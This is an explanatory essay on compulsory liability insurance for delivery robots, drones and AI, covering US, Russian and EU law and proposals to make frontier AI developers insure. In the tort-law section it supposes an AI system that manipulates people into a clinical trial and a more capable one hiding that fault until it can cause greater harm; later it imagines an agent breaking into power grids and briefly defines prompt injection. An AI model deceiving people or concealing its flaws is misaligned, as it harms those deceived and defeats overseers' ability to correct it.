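US statutes use the term "personal delivery device" for a small robot that carries goods along pavements and crossings. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017, according to FindLaw, and *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* (2020) lists 13 states that had one by 2020. Most of them required each robot to carry a unique identifying mark, a human to monitor it remotely, and the operator to hold at least $100,000 of general liability cover. (California has a separate rule for companies that test driverless cars.)

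Robot companies helped bring about these laws. Smart Cities Dive reports that Starship worked on bills in 2017 and 2018 that suited its own robot, which holds around 20 pounds of goods, and that Amazon and FedEx then pushed for laws that suited theirs. FedEx's robot could carry 100 pounds, but the usual insurance minimum stayed the same. North Carolina and Pennsylvania both chose $100,000 in 2020, matching Florida's earlier law. The minimum does not depend on the robot's weight, unlike the minimums in the European table for aircraft, and the statutes contain no explanation of why $100,000 is enough.

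The states also attach the sum to different things:

- The North Carolina General Assembly's *Insurance* (2020) requires at least $100,000 "per claim".
- The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Insurance and liability* requires at least $100,000 "per incident".
- The Florida House of Representatives (2017) publishes a statute that requires $100,000 for the "combined operations" of all the robots under a company's control. The West Virginia Legislature adopted the same phrase.
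- The Georgia General Assembly's *O.C.G.A. § 40-6-327* (2022) requires the owner to hold at least $250,000 "for any personal delivery device".

These differences matter much more when many robots run the same software than when one robot knocks over one pedestrian. Suppose a company sends a faulty update to its fleet, and that afternoon 40 robots each injure someone, causing losses of $30,000 per person, or $1.2 million in total. The company has bought only the minimum cover required by law.

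Under North Carolina's wording, each victim's $30,000 claim is below $100,000, so the insurer should pay all of them in full. The exception would be a policy with a yearly cap, which the statute doesn't mention. Under Florida's wording, a single $100,000 policy seems to satisfy the law for the whole fleet. If the victims share it equally, each receives $2,500 and must pursue the company for the other $27,500. Pennsylvania's result depends on whether a court counts 40 incidents or treats the faulty update as a single incident.

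Arizona's law, as published on LegalFix, lets a local authority authorise an alternative to the $100,000 minimum. Washington State law requires operators to report injuries, and property damage above a threshold, to local police within 48 hours. Insurers could learn from such records, which cyber insurers lacked.

Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas vetoed a delivery robot bill in 2022, partly because the legislature still had to clarify the minimum liability provisions, Smart Cities Dive reports.

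### Russia's insurance rule for AI trials

Russia comes closest to requiring insurance for AI as such, though the requirement applies only to trials. A 2020 law lets the government set up an "experimental legal regime", which relaxes ordinary rules for named participants in a set area and for a set time so that they can try out new technology. The trials have included remote medical consultations and highly automated vehicles.

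A 2024 amendment, Law 169-FZ, has required insurance for these trials since 5 January 2025. *Possible Directions for Insuring the Risks of Using AI Technologies* (Chugunov, 2025) quotes the new provision, which requires each trial's programme to include terms on insuring participants' liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from AI. The programme must also set the minimum sum and list the insured risks and events. According to an official summary on a Russian district's website, the duty applies to companies and sole traders.

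The law makes insurance compulsory without naming an amount. This has an advantage, since a remote consultation and a driverless lorry can do very different kinds of damage. But Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, argue that the statute should fix the sum, the insured events and the payment procedure. They reason that the legislature owes participants precise terms because participants cannot refuse the insurance. They also want the duty to insure to extend to environmental damage.

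Their more serious complaint is that the law does not make clear who is liable. Several specialists work on an AI system at different stages, and under Russia's Civil Code a liability policy can protect only the person who bears the liability, either the buyer or someone else named in the policy. If a clinic in a trial insures itself and a court then holds the software developer liable, the clinic's policy pays the patient nothing. Parliament could have settled this in its AI law of July 2026, but the law firm Pepeliaev Group (2026) reports that the adopted version dropped the bill's detailed allocation of liability.

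Under the Russian scheme, when AI harms someone during a trial, the regulator must form a commission to establish what happened, and the commission's conclusions can lead the authorities to suspend a participant, according to Garant's *Procedure for the Work of the Commission for Reviewing Cases of Harm* (2025). The insurer does not control this investigation, even if it would prefer to keep an embarrassing finding quiet.

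### Other national AI laws

Kazakhstan came close to a general mandate. Kupbayeva reports in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* that the Senate changed the bill's voluntary liability insurance to mandatory insurance and that the lower house agreed. The law the president signed in November 2025 is much vaguer. Article 24 of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides, in an unofficial translation, that insurance of liability for AI damage "is carried out in accordance with the laws" of the country. It doesn't specify a sum or an insured party, and it doesn't use the law's minimal, medium and high risk categories to determine who must insure. Unless another statute supplies those details, the owner of an AI system can't tell what policy to buy.

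Article 29 of Vietnam's *Law 134/2025/QH15* (2025), in effect since March 2026, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate anyone the system injures, even if the deployer followed all the rules. The exceptions are damage the victim caused intentionally and events such as force majeure. The deployer can recover the money from the developer or provider only if the two have agreed to that. Article 29 does not require the deployer to carry insurance, so a small company could owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault and be unable to pay it.

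Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) and Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan AI Basic Act* (2026) both describe a provision in Taiwan's AI Basic Act that requires the government to clarify liability for high-risk AI and establish mechanisms for remedies, compensation or insurance. A compensation fund without insurance would apparently satisfy it. None of these three laws clearly requires an AI company to buy a specific amount of cover.

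### How far the comparison with AI goes

Supporters of an AI mandate can cite the insurance rules for drones and delivery robots as proof that legislatures can write one. There is much less evidence that these rules work. Very little seems to be public about how many operators comply, what they pay or how often victims collect, and without such figures nobody can tell whether requiring a $100,000 policy has made robots safer.

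A drone insurance mandate depends on a registered drone, a known operator and an official's ability to demand proof of cover before take-off. Russia's trials are similar because participants are named and need permission to take part. Some uses of AI also fit this pattern well. A hospital that installs an AI diagnostic system, or a company that puts AI in control of a crane, is easy to identify and may already need a licence, which a regulator could make conditional on insurance.

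The drone insurance rules fit general-purpose AI models badly. Thousands of companies may run the same model for different purposes, and a developer that has released the model's weights may not know who they are. When someone copies a model file, there is no step like a drone's take-off before which a regulator could demand proof of insurance. A regulator could demand it before a developer trains a model or offers it to the public, but that would bind the developer, whereas the drone rules bind the operator.

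Mass also has no clear equivalent for language models. A 30 kg drone can injure only the people it can reach, and anyone can weigh it before the flight. The harm a language model could do depends mostly on what its user connects it to. One office might use a model to draft letters, while another uses the same model to move money or run boilers.

The type of loss differs too. The European regulation's preamble describes third-party cover as insurance for death, injury and property damage caused by accidents. An AI law that borrowed this definition would leave out purely financial losses, as the EU's product liability directive does.

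The biggest difference is in whether losses tend to occur together. An insurer covering 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance a year of a €500,000 accident, would expect ten accidents a year, costing €5 million in total. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 in one year is below 1 in 500, so €10 million will nearly always cover the claims.

Suppose instead that 1,000 businesses all use one AI model, with a 1% chance each year that a fault in the model causes a €500,000 loss at every business at once. The expected cost is still €5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes €500 million in the other. An insurer that held €10 million could pay only 2% of each victim's loss. A premium equal to expected losses is the same in both cases, but the second insurer needs access to fifty times as much money.

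Drones and robots also have this problem to some extent, as the faulty update shows. Insurers can accept it while fleets are small and each robot can do only limited damage. Neither condition holds for a model that millions of people use.

Some parts of the drone rules would still transfer to AI. An AI law could presume that a registered party is the operator until that party proves otherwise. It could also forbid insurers to exclude sabotage and hijacking, which for AI would mean hackers taking over a system. Insurers might refuse to sell such cover, and the aviation rules already allow for that. If an airline cannot buy war or terrorism cover with a limit that renews after each accident, it may buy a policy with one total limit instead. The Commission can also decide how operators should prove compliance if the insurance market fails in exceptional circumstances.

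The American robot statutes are riskier to copy. If an AI law required $100,000 of insurance for a company's "combined operations", as Florida's statute does for robots, a company could run a million agents under one $100,000 policy.

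## The European Parliament's plan for high-risk AI

The drone and robot mandates each cover one kind of machine. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a broader law that would require the operators of every AI system on an official high-risk list to carry liability insurance. Parliament's plan remains the best-known proposal for an AI insurance mandate, although the European Commission never turned it into a bill.

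### The robotics resolution and the Expert Group

The European Parliament (2017) first suggested compulsory insurance in a February resolution on robots. The insurance, modelled on car insurance, was one possible answer to the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an autonomous robot injures someone. Parliament noted that robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible, whereas car insurance covers drivers' mistakes. A fund could pay where no insurance existed.

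The resolution only asked the Commission to study these options, along with limited liability for manufacturers, owners or users who paid into a fund or insured jointly, and a future legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Insurers objected on the day of the vote. EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) quotes an official of Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, who was concerned by the request to consider a "blanket compulsory insurance scheme".

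The Commission then appointed a group of lawyers and other academics, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, to study liability. Its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, recommends strict liability for operators of technology that could typically cause significant harm in public places. Under its test for insurance, a mandate becomes more suitable as the possible harm becomes more frequent or severe and the operator becomes less likely to be able to pay victims itself.

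The group warned against automatically requiring insurance for an activity. Some operators can pay claims from their own funds, and insurers may refuse to cover a technology with no claims history, in which case a mandate would amount to a ban. The group suggested two partial remedies: capping the operator's liability, so that insurers know the most they could lose, and accepting other forms of financial security in place of a policy. Parliament adopted the cap but largely ignored the alternatives to insurance.

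### Who would have had to insure

The European Parliament cannot normally introduce legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is such a request, with a full draft regulation attached. Members adopted the request by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft would list every high-risk AI system in an annex. The operator of a listed system would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused, even if the system had acted autonomously. The operator could avoid liability only by showing that force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control, had caused the harm. The law would presume operators of unlisted systems to be at fault unless they proved that they had taken proper care, and it would not require them to insure.

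"High risk" in this draft means a significant potential to harm people at random, beyond what they could reasonably expect. The recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law) give the example of people in a public square, who don't know the system is there and never agreed to it. They contrast this with hospital surgery, where the patient has usually consented. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed six months later, uses the same term for a different and much more varied set of systems.

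Suppose that a contractor cleans a city's streets with driverless sweepers, and that a software company continuously updates their navigation and supplies the map data. The contractor is the frontend operator, because it has some control over the risk and benefits from the sweepers' work. The software company is the backend operator, because it keeps defining how the technology behaves and provides essential support. Article 4(4) gives each of them its own duty:

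- The contractor must make sure that liability insurance covers the operation of the sweepers.
- The software company must make sure that business or product liability insurance covers its services.

Both policies must cover the sums that the draft lets victims recover. Cover an operator already holds under another compulsory scheme counts if it is large enough. If the annex had listed drones, the €780,000 aviation minimum for a light drone would have been too small, because the draft allows up to €2 million for injuries. A courier company with only that minimum would have had to buy at least €1.22 million more cover. "Voluntary corporate insurance funds" also count if they cover the full sums. The draft doesn't define these funds, so it is unclear whether a rich company could set aside its own money instead of buying insurance.

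The two operators are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the whole amount from either. The one that pays can then recover part of it from the other, according to how much control each had over the risk. Joint liability gives victims some protection if, for example, the contractor illegally lets its policy lapse and goes bankrupt, because the software company's insurer can still pay.

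The definition of a backend operator is less clear. Galbois-Lehalle (2021), in *AI and Civil Liability*, points out that it seems to require a company both to define the technology's features and to provide data. A software company that bought its maps from a data broker might argue that it was not a backend operator and so had no duty to insure. The draft's definition of "operator" also excludes any backend operator whose liability the Product Liability Directive already covers. Yet the same resolution asks the Commission to extend that directive to backend operators. If the Commission had acted on both the draft and this request, it would have been hard to say which backend operators still had a duty under Article 4(4).

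Enforcement is the weakest part of the draft. It sets no penalty for going uninsured, does not require operators to show anyone a certificate, and names no authority to check compliance. The aviation regulation, by contrast, requires officials to stop uninsured aircraft from taking off. The draft also gives victims no right to claim directly from the insurer, which the Expert Group had suggested for risks that resemble those of road traffic. National law might have filled some of these gaps, but the draft does not require member states to fill them.

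### How much victims could collect

Article 5 limits what an operator of a high-risk system has to pay to €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. The second category is broader than anything in today's Product Liability Directive. It protects companies as well as people, so the shopkeeper whose stock was ruined by the heating system could have recovered the loss if the annex had listed that system.

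When several people suffer harm from the same operation of the same system and their claims together exceed the maximum, Article 5(2) reduces each claim in proportion. Each victim receives

claim × (maximum ÷ total of all claims).

Suppose a sweeper mounts the pavement and injures five people, each with losses of €1 million. The claims total €5 million but the maximum is €2 million, so each person receives 40%, or €400,000. With fifty such victims, each would receive €40,000.

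The cap limits the operator's liability as well as the insurer's payment, so the victims could not collect the missing €600,000 each under the regulation, even from an operator that could easily pay it. They could still sue the manufacturer under product liability law if they could prove a defect, or rely on a contract if they had one. The draft does not list ordinary negligence among the other claims that remain open, so it is uncertain whether they could sue a careless operator for the remainder under national law.

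A €2 million cap weakens the argument that insurance makes firms more careful, because it gives every operator, however rich, the limited incentive of a judgment-proof firm. In the five-victim accident, the operator and its insurer together bear only 40% of the harm to people, so they have only 40% of the incentive they should have to prevent it.

The text also contradicts itself on whether the maximum applies to each victim or to the whole event. According to Recital 16, the maximum can be much lower than the one in product liability law because it concerns the harm of "a single person resulting from a single operation". Article 5(1) likewise refers to harm to "an affected person". On that reading, each of the five victims has a separate maximum of €2 million and receives the full €1 million. But Article 5(2), which shares out one maximum among several people, would then serve almost no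 purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study that Parliament commissioned, applies the maximum to the whole event. This is probably right, because the recitals of a European law, unlike its articles, are not binding.

The contradiction seems to be left over from an earlier version. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who steered the file through Parliament, wrote the first draft in May 2020. *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020) set a "maximum total amount" of €10 million for death or injury to "one or several persons", and €2 million for property. The matching recital referred to a single operation rather than a single person. The adopted text lowered the sums and made them limits per person, but kept the draft's rule for sharing a total.

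An insurer would have needed to know which reading was correct. The table assumes that every victim has losses of €1 million.

| Reading | Each of 5 victims receives | Each of 50 victims receives | Total paid to 50 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft: €10m per operation | €1m | €200,000 | €10m |
| Adopted Article 5(2): €2m per operation | €400,000 | €40,000 | €2m |
| Adopted recital 16: €2m per person | €1m | €1m | €50m |

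Article 6 also contains a smaller error. It lists what the compensation must include, such as medical bills, lost earnings, funeral costs and maintenance for dependants, but for people who survive their injuries it refers to the €1 million maximum for property instead of the €2 million maximum for injury. Voss's draft has the same error, and nobody corrected it.

The word "operation" could have caused as much trouble as "incident" does in the American robot statutes. Suppose a faulty update makes 40 sweepers injure one person each, with losses of €200,000 per person. If each sweeper is a separate AI system, every victim is paid in full. If the shared software is the system and the bad update is one operation, the claims total €8 million and each victim receives €50,000 under the €2 million cap. The draft defines an AI system to include both software and software built into a device, so either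 side could have cited the definition.

Galbois-Lehalle objects that the caps conflict with the principle of full compensation for victims. She also objects that they can leave people worse off when the system is more dangerous, because the draft leaves compensation for unlisted systems to national law, which may set no maximum. This second objection holds only for large accidents. A sole victim who has lost €1 million is better off under strict liability, since the cap does not affect the claim and the operator cannot plead that it was careful. For each of the five victims of the sweeper, the choice is between a certain €400,000 and a lawsuit for €1 million that might fail. On average, the lawsuit is better for them if their chance of winning is above 40%, and the presumption of fault might well raise it above that level.

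The caps also fit poorly with Parliament's 2017 position that a future law should not limit damages for injury merely because a robot caused it.

### Voss's list and the blank annex

Voss's draft named five kinds of high-risk system:

- drones;
- vehicles that can drive themselves without a human ready to take over;
- autonomous traffic management systems;
- autonomous robots;
- autonomous machines for cleaning public places.

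The annex is blank in the version Parliament adopted, so members agreed on a duty to insure but not on any AI systems it would cover.

The original idea centred on physical systems. Four of the five entries on the list are machines that move among strangers, and the fifth directs traffic. The list includes nothing like a chatbot or a system that decides who gets a loan. Aircraft and motor vehicles already had their own insurance rules, so the new duty would have mattered most for robots, cleaning machines, traffic systems and, in the adopted version, the backend operators that support them. Voss had imposed the duty only on the deployer and left backend operators under product liability law.

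Under the adopted text, the Commission would review the annex at least every six months, with advice from a committee of national experts and interested groups. Each change would take effect six months after adoption. Parliament wanted the risk assessment to start at the same time as the product safety assessment, because a dangerous system might otherwise reach the market before anyone had classified it and run without compulsory insurance.

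Parliament also proposed a harsher solution in the resolution. An unlisted system that had caused repeated serious incidents would become subject to strict liability, and if the Commission then listed it, the listing would apply from the first proven incident. An operator could therefore have become strictly liable for an accident that happened when it had no duty to insure, and insurers do not cover accidents that are already known. As Galbois-Lehalle observes, this proposal was not included in the draft regulation, and Parliament did not specify who would decide whether incidents had been repeated or how many were required.

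### Parliament's doubts about the insurance market

In his draft, Voss predicted that the market would "develop and offer a fitting solution" if operators needed a new kind of policy. In the adopted resolution, the European Parliament is much less confident. It acknowledges that insurers have little data on AI accidents and cannot foresee how the technology will develop, which makes it hard to design policies. It fears that a mandate left entirely to the market would produce one standard policy for very different systems, at excessive prices. Operators would then choose the cheapest policy over the best one. High premiums could also hold back research.

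The plan's remedies are modest. The Commission should work with insurers to create affordable policies using data. It should also investigate how far AI liability can be insured, perhaps by attaching the insurance to the product instead of the responsible person. Every three years it would report on accidents, claims and the compensation insurers paid. Parliament rejected a permanent European compensation fund paid for by taxpayers, but encouraged temporary national funds for exceptional cases.

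Parliament wanted someone to find out whether the risk was insurable, but its draft would have made insurance compulsory without waiting for the findings. Unless its existing cover counted, an operator that could not find a policy would have had no way to comply. The Expert Group had described this problem a year earlier and suggested accepting other forms of security.

Later evidence from the United States supports the concern about data more than the one about the sums. CSIS reports that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. But the specialist insurers that cover AI offer limits of up to $25 million to $50 million per customer, many times the €2 million in Parliament's draft, so an operator of street sweepers might have found a €2 million policy. If recital 16 was right that the maximum applied to each victim,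 however, an insurer would have had no fixed total to price.

### What the Commission proposed instead

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals, a revision of the Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive. The second answered Parliament's request but was far narrower. According to Bertolini, it would have left national fault-based law in place and made it easier to use, by obliging companies to disclose evidence and letting courts presume fault or causation in some cases. It contained neither strict liability for operators nor a duty to insure.

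The proposal postponed those questions. Insurance Europe describes a planned review of whether strict liability or mandatory insurance was needed, and its later paper dates the review to five years after member states had written the directive into national law. Even with quick adoption, the review was unlikely to happen before 2030. The insurers didn't want a mandate then either. They argued that compulsory insurance works only in "mature and homogenous markets", and that insurers must stay free to set their own terms. They have a commercial interest in that freedom, but their argument about markets is similar to what the Expert Group and Parliament had said about missing data.

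The directive never reached the review stage. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes national governments as largely indifferent to it, and some diplomats doubted it was needed once product liability law covered software. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed it for withdrawal. Voss wanted to keep working on it, but in May Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it later that year.

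The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, but it does not require insurance and does not normally apply to operators such as the contractor that runs the sweepers. If a sweeper with no defect hits someone, the victim must rely on national law. The contractor will be insured only if that law or its customers require it, or if it chooses to buy cover itself.

Some countries have passed laws on particular machines. Bertolini cites a 2021 German statute that allows driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas and amends the law on compulsory car insurance. The statute covers one item from Voss's list in one country, and it is the sort of piecemeal national legislation that Parliament had hoped to prevent.

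### Proposals since the withdrawal

Bertolini's study is the most detailed attempt to revive the 2020 plan. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, preferably in a regulation that applies directly in every member state, but departs from two of Parliament's main choices.

Bertolini's first change would have the victim claim against a single operator, the last business that controlled the AI and used it to provide a product or service. That business would insure, pass the premium on in its prices and recover money from its suppliers where they were to blame. Under the 2020 definition, a self-driving car might have many operators, including its manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company behind a connected road. If each were liable only for the risk it controlled, the victim would still have to work out which risk caused the crash. If all were liable for everything,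 each would have to insure against accidents it could not have prevented.

Duplicated insurance does add costs, but the objection is easy to overstate. Four operators with €2 million policies hold €8 million of cover for an accident for which Article 5(2) limits total compensation to €2 million. The insurers' expected payments do not quadruple, because victims are paid only once. The extra costs come from selling four policies, assessing four customers and arguing afterwards about who pays. In return, victims have four policies to claim on. Checking that a policy exists matters much more when there is a single operator, because victims then depend on one policy.

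The second change is to abolish the caps. Bertolini argues that a maximum of €2 million may be far too high for a smart-home device and "absolutely inadequate" for a driverless car accident with several victims. This is persuasive, but the law would still need to set an amount of compulsory insurance, since no insurer sells unlimited cover for a risk like this. Parliament set liability and insurance together, but a law could require €2 million of insurance and leave the operator liable for the rest. After the sweeper accident, the insurer would still pay €2 million, and the five victims could pursue the contractor for the other €3 million. They might not recover all of it, but a solvent contractor would have to pay.

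Bertolini would also use the AI Act's high-risk category to decide which systems the rule covers, mainly for consistency, but acknowledges that lawmakers did not base the category on measured risk. Because companies can argue that their systems fall outside it, Bertolini recommends an official procedure to settle the matter before an accident happens. Without one, an operator might learn only in court that it should have been insured. Parliament's closed list would have been clearer, but it was never filled in.

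Other calls for new legislation concentrate on liability. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues for a directly applicable regulation. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wants uniform European rules that make the companies behind AI models bear the cost of the risks they create. Voss's aide Kai Zenner also argues for liability rules in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, and treats insurance as a likely result of them. He adds that, by the Commission's estimate, 85% of products and services sold in the single market are already insured. That figure covers products and services of every kind, so it is weak evidence that a company running an autonomous system in a public place has a policy that would pay its victims.

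## Proposals to make frontier AI developers insure

The European Parliament planned for accidents costing up to a few million euros, such as a street sweeper hitting pedestrians. Other proposals concern the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, whose worst accidents could cost thousands of times more. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether the insurance should cover catastrophes, everyday losses such as an injury to one person, or both.

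### Charging developers for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance with strict liability and an unusual use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Weil was still presenting this combination in February 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026).

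Strict liability is meant to fix a weakness in negligence law. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects courts to ask likewise whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm either way, as a company that blasts rock with dynamite already does.

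Strict liability still doesn't help when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would therefore make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. But the case also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might hide it until it could do far more damage. Weil wants the court to add punitive damages for the risk of that larger disaster.

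This method works better when near misses are more common relative to catastrophes. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and developers can expect 1,000 near misses for each one. Punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would then make developers pay the full expected cost in advance. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Weil accepts that the method would fail in that case.

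Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. Punitive damages should therefore depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also reduce the risk of a large one, which a court would find hard to judge.

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks courts could change both rules, but not for AI alone, so legislation is the more likely route. Legislation would also give developers advance notice, whereas courts can act only once a case reaches them.

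Developers would need insurance before training a system and again before deploying it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, explains that the required cover would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, based first on the developer's predictions and later on test results. A developer that saw no danger would still have to find an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford. The requirement matters most where near misses are rare, because the threat of punitive damages is weakest there.

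To set the required amount, regulators would have to estimate the most harm that each system is likely to cause. Yet Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure that risk in advance. The two positions are partly compatible because a regulator can estimate how bad an accident might be without knowing how likely it is, but an insurer needs both estimates to set a premium.

The insurance might also not cover the punitive damages. California and New York, for example, do not let insurers pay them, so a fully insured developer there would have to pay the $10 billion itself unless the legislature changed the rule.

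### A separate rule for catastrophes

Weil's scheme does not separate everyday losses from catastrophes, but Trout's 2024 scheme does. It applies only to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout suggests several possible criteria for recognising one:

- losses above a set amount of money;
- a specific technical failure;
- a type of threat, such as a biological or nuclear weapon;
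- harm to particular people or things, such as critical infrastructure.

The paper does not choose among these or set the amount. An insurer would need a much more precise definition, because "easily could have" would encourage a lawsuit over every alarming incident.

Liability for a critical occurrence would be strict, though the developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not from a hospital or bank that used the model. Insurers could then commit all their money for this risk to a few developers instead of spreading it over everyone in the supply chain.

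Finally, the proposal would cap liability. Trout argues that a developer's assets already limit what victims can collect, so a legal cap far above those assets, backed by insurance, would still be an improvement. Trout also suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity, without making them more careful. American law on nuclear accidents also combines a liability cap with insurance.

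Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Capping liability makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and nobody yet knows how to do that for frontier AI. Trout's later article (2025) supports Weil here. It argues that competition may be pushing developers to deploy AI too widely, and if so, a higher cap has the advantage of making them deploy less.

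### Losses too large for any insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also objects to Weil's proposed punitive damages, arguing that they might violate the constitutional right to due process, that related near misses may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the larger risk inconsistently. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

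Trout would instead have the government insure the risks that private insurers cannot. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance that a run leads to a $5 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee could be set at the expected cost of $500 million.

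Developers would be tempted to give low estimates. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict that 20% of the group will call a certain disaster likely, and 35% do, the people who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, honesty is each person's best strategy if they expect nearly everyone else to be honest. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

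The method rewards experts for honesty but not for accuracy, so they can all score well while making the same mistake. With disasters this rare, there may be no record that would reveal the error. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even the government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so for the worst risks the scheme is in effect a tax on dangerous training runs that would help pay for safety research.

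### Broad cover or deep cover

The 2025 article returns to private insurance and compares two mandates. Trout calls the first broad, shallow and permissive, and the second narrow, deep and restrictive.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
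| Required limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or system-wide failures caused by AI agents |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own captive | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no captives that insure a single developer |

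Trout expects that insurers would willingly sell the policies the broad mandate requires. Several would compete for the new business, keep their limits low and wait to learn the risk from claims. If the law accepted financially weak insurers, some might charge too little. Each insurer would have many small customers and little reason to study any of them closely. The largest developers would insure themselves. Businesses would at least have a clearer idea of what their policies cover, because insurers would probably exclude AI from general policies and sell the cover separately.

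Under the narrow mandate, one bad year could cost an insurer billions, so it would have to work out in advance how a disaster might happen rather than wait for claims. Trout would also require the insurer to search for threats nobody has considered, because insurers' worst surprises, such as the September 11 attacks, have come from risks they had not thought to price.

Developers would have difficulty finding an insurer. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At 10%, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year, and the insurer would break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten years. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million, but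 the narrow mandate requires at least $2 billion.

The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. If they will not form one, Trout argues that the state should threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators can force insurance companies to join. Without either, the mandate could halt frontier AI development, which Trout does not want.

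Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the 2025 article. Any mandate would probably increase demand for that insurance. But the narrow mandate would give most of the new business to a single mutual or pool, so Trout's preference for it does not obviously favour the company.

### An injury and a blackout under each mandate

Suppose a small building firm uses an AI agent to schedule its cranes. The agent makes a mistake, a load falls, and a passer-by suffers losses of $3 million. The firm is liable but has only $500,000 and no insurance. In a second case, an agent breaks into the control systems of several electricity companies and causes a long blackout that costs other people $30 billion. The agent's developer is liable but has only $5 billion.

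If nobody else has to pay and the policies have no deductibles, the victims collect these amounts:

| Mandate | Injury ($3m) | Blackout ($30bn) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $5bn |
| Broad, with critical infrastructure excluded | $3m | $5bn |
| Broad, with no such exclusion | $3m | $5.1bn |
| Narrow, with $2bn of cover | $500,000 | $7bn |
| Both, with critical infrastructure excluded from the broad policy | $3m | $7bn |

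The broad mandate helps the passer-by a lot but barely helps the victims of the blackout. The narrow mandate raises the share of losses that the blackout's victims recover from 17% to 23%, and does nothing for the passer-by. Trout prefers the narrow mandate because it might make a blackout less likely, an effect the table does not measure.

The premium alone is unlikely to achieve that. The developer in the earlier example could halve its risk of a $100 billion accident for $200 million a year. With $2 billion of cover priced at the expected cost of claims, the precaution would save the developer $60 million a year, up from $50 million without insurance. Even if the insurer charged 10% of the limit and halved that price for careful developers, the saving would be $150 million, still less than the precaution costs. The insurer would have to require the precaution as a condition of cover.

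A legislature could adopt both mandates, since the need to prevent catastrophes is no reason to leave an injured passer-by uncompensated. Trout objects that the broad mandate would hardly reduce harm, but compensation is also a benefit. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could make insurance against injury much more expensive and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

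### Pricing, lobbying and public regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff's main objection is that insurers cannot tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout admits that this is a serious problem but points out that a government agency would face it too, since most of the experts work for the developers. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. An insurer can also require specific safeguards without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. For example, it might refuse to cover a company whose AI agents have no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agents read.

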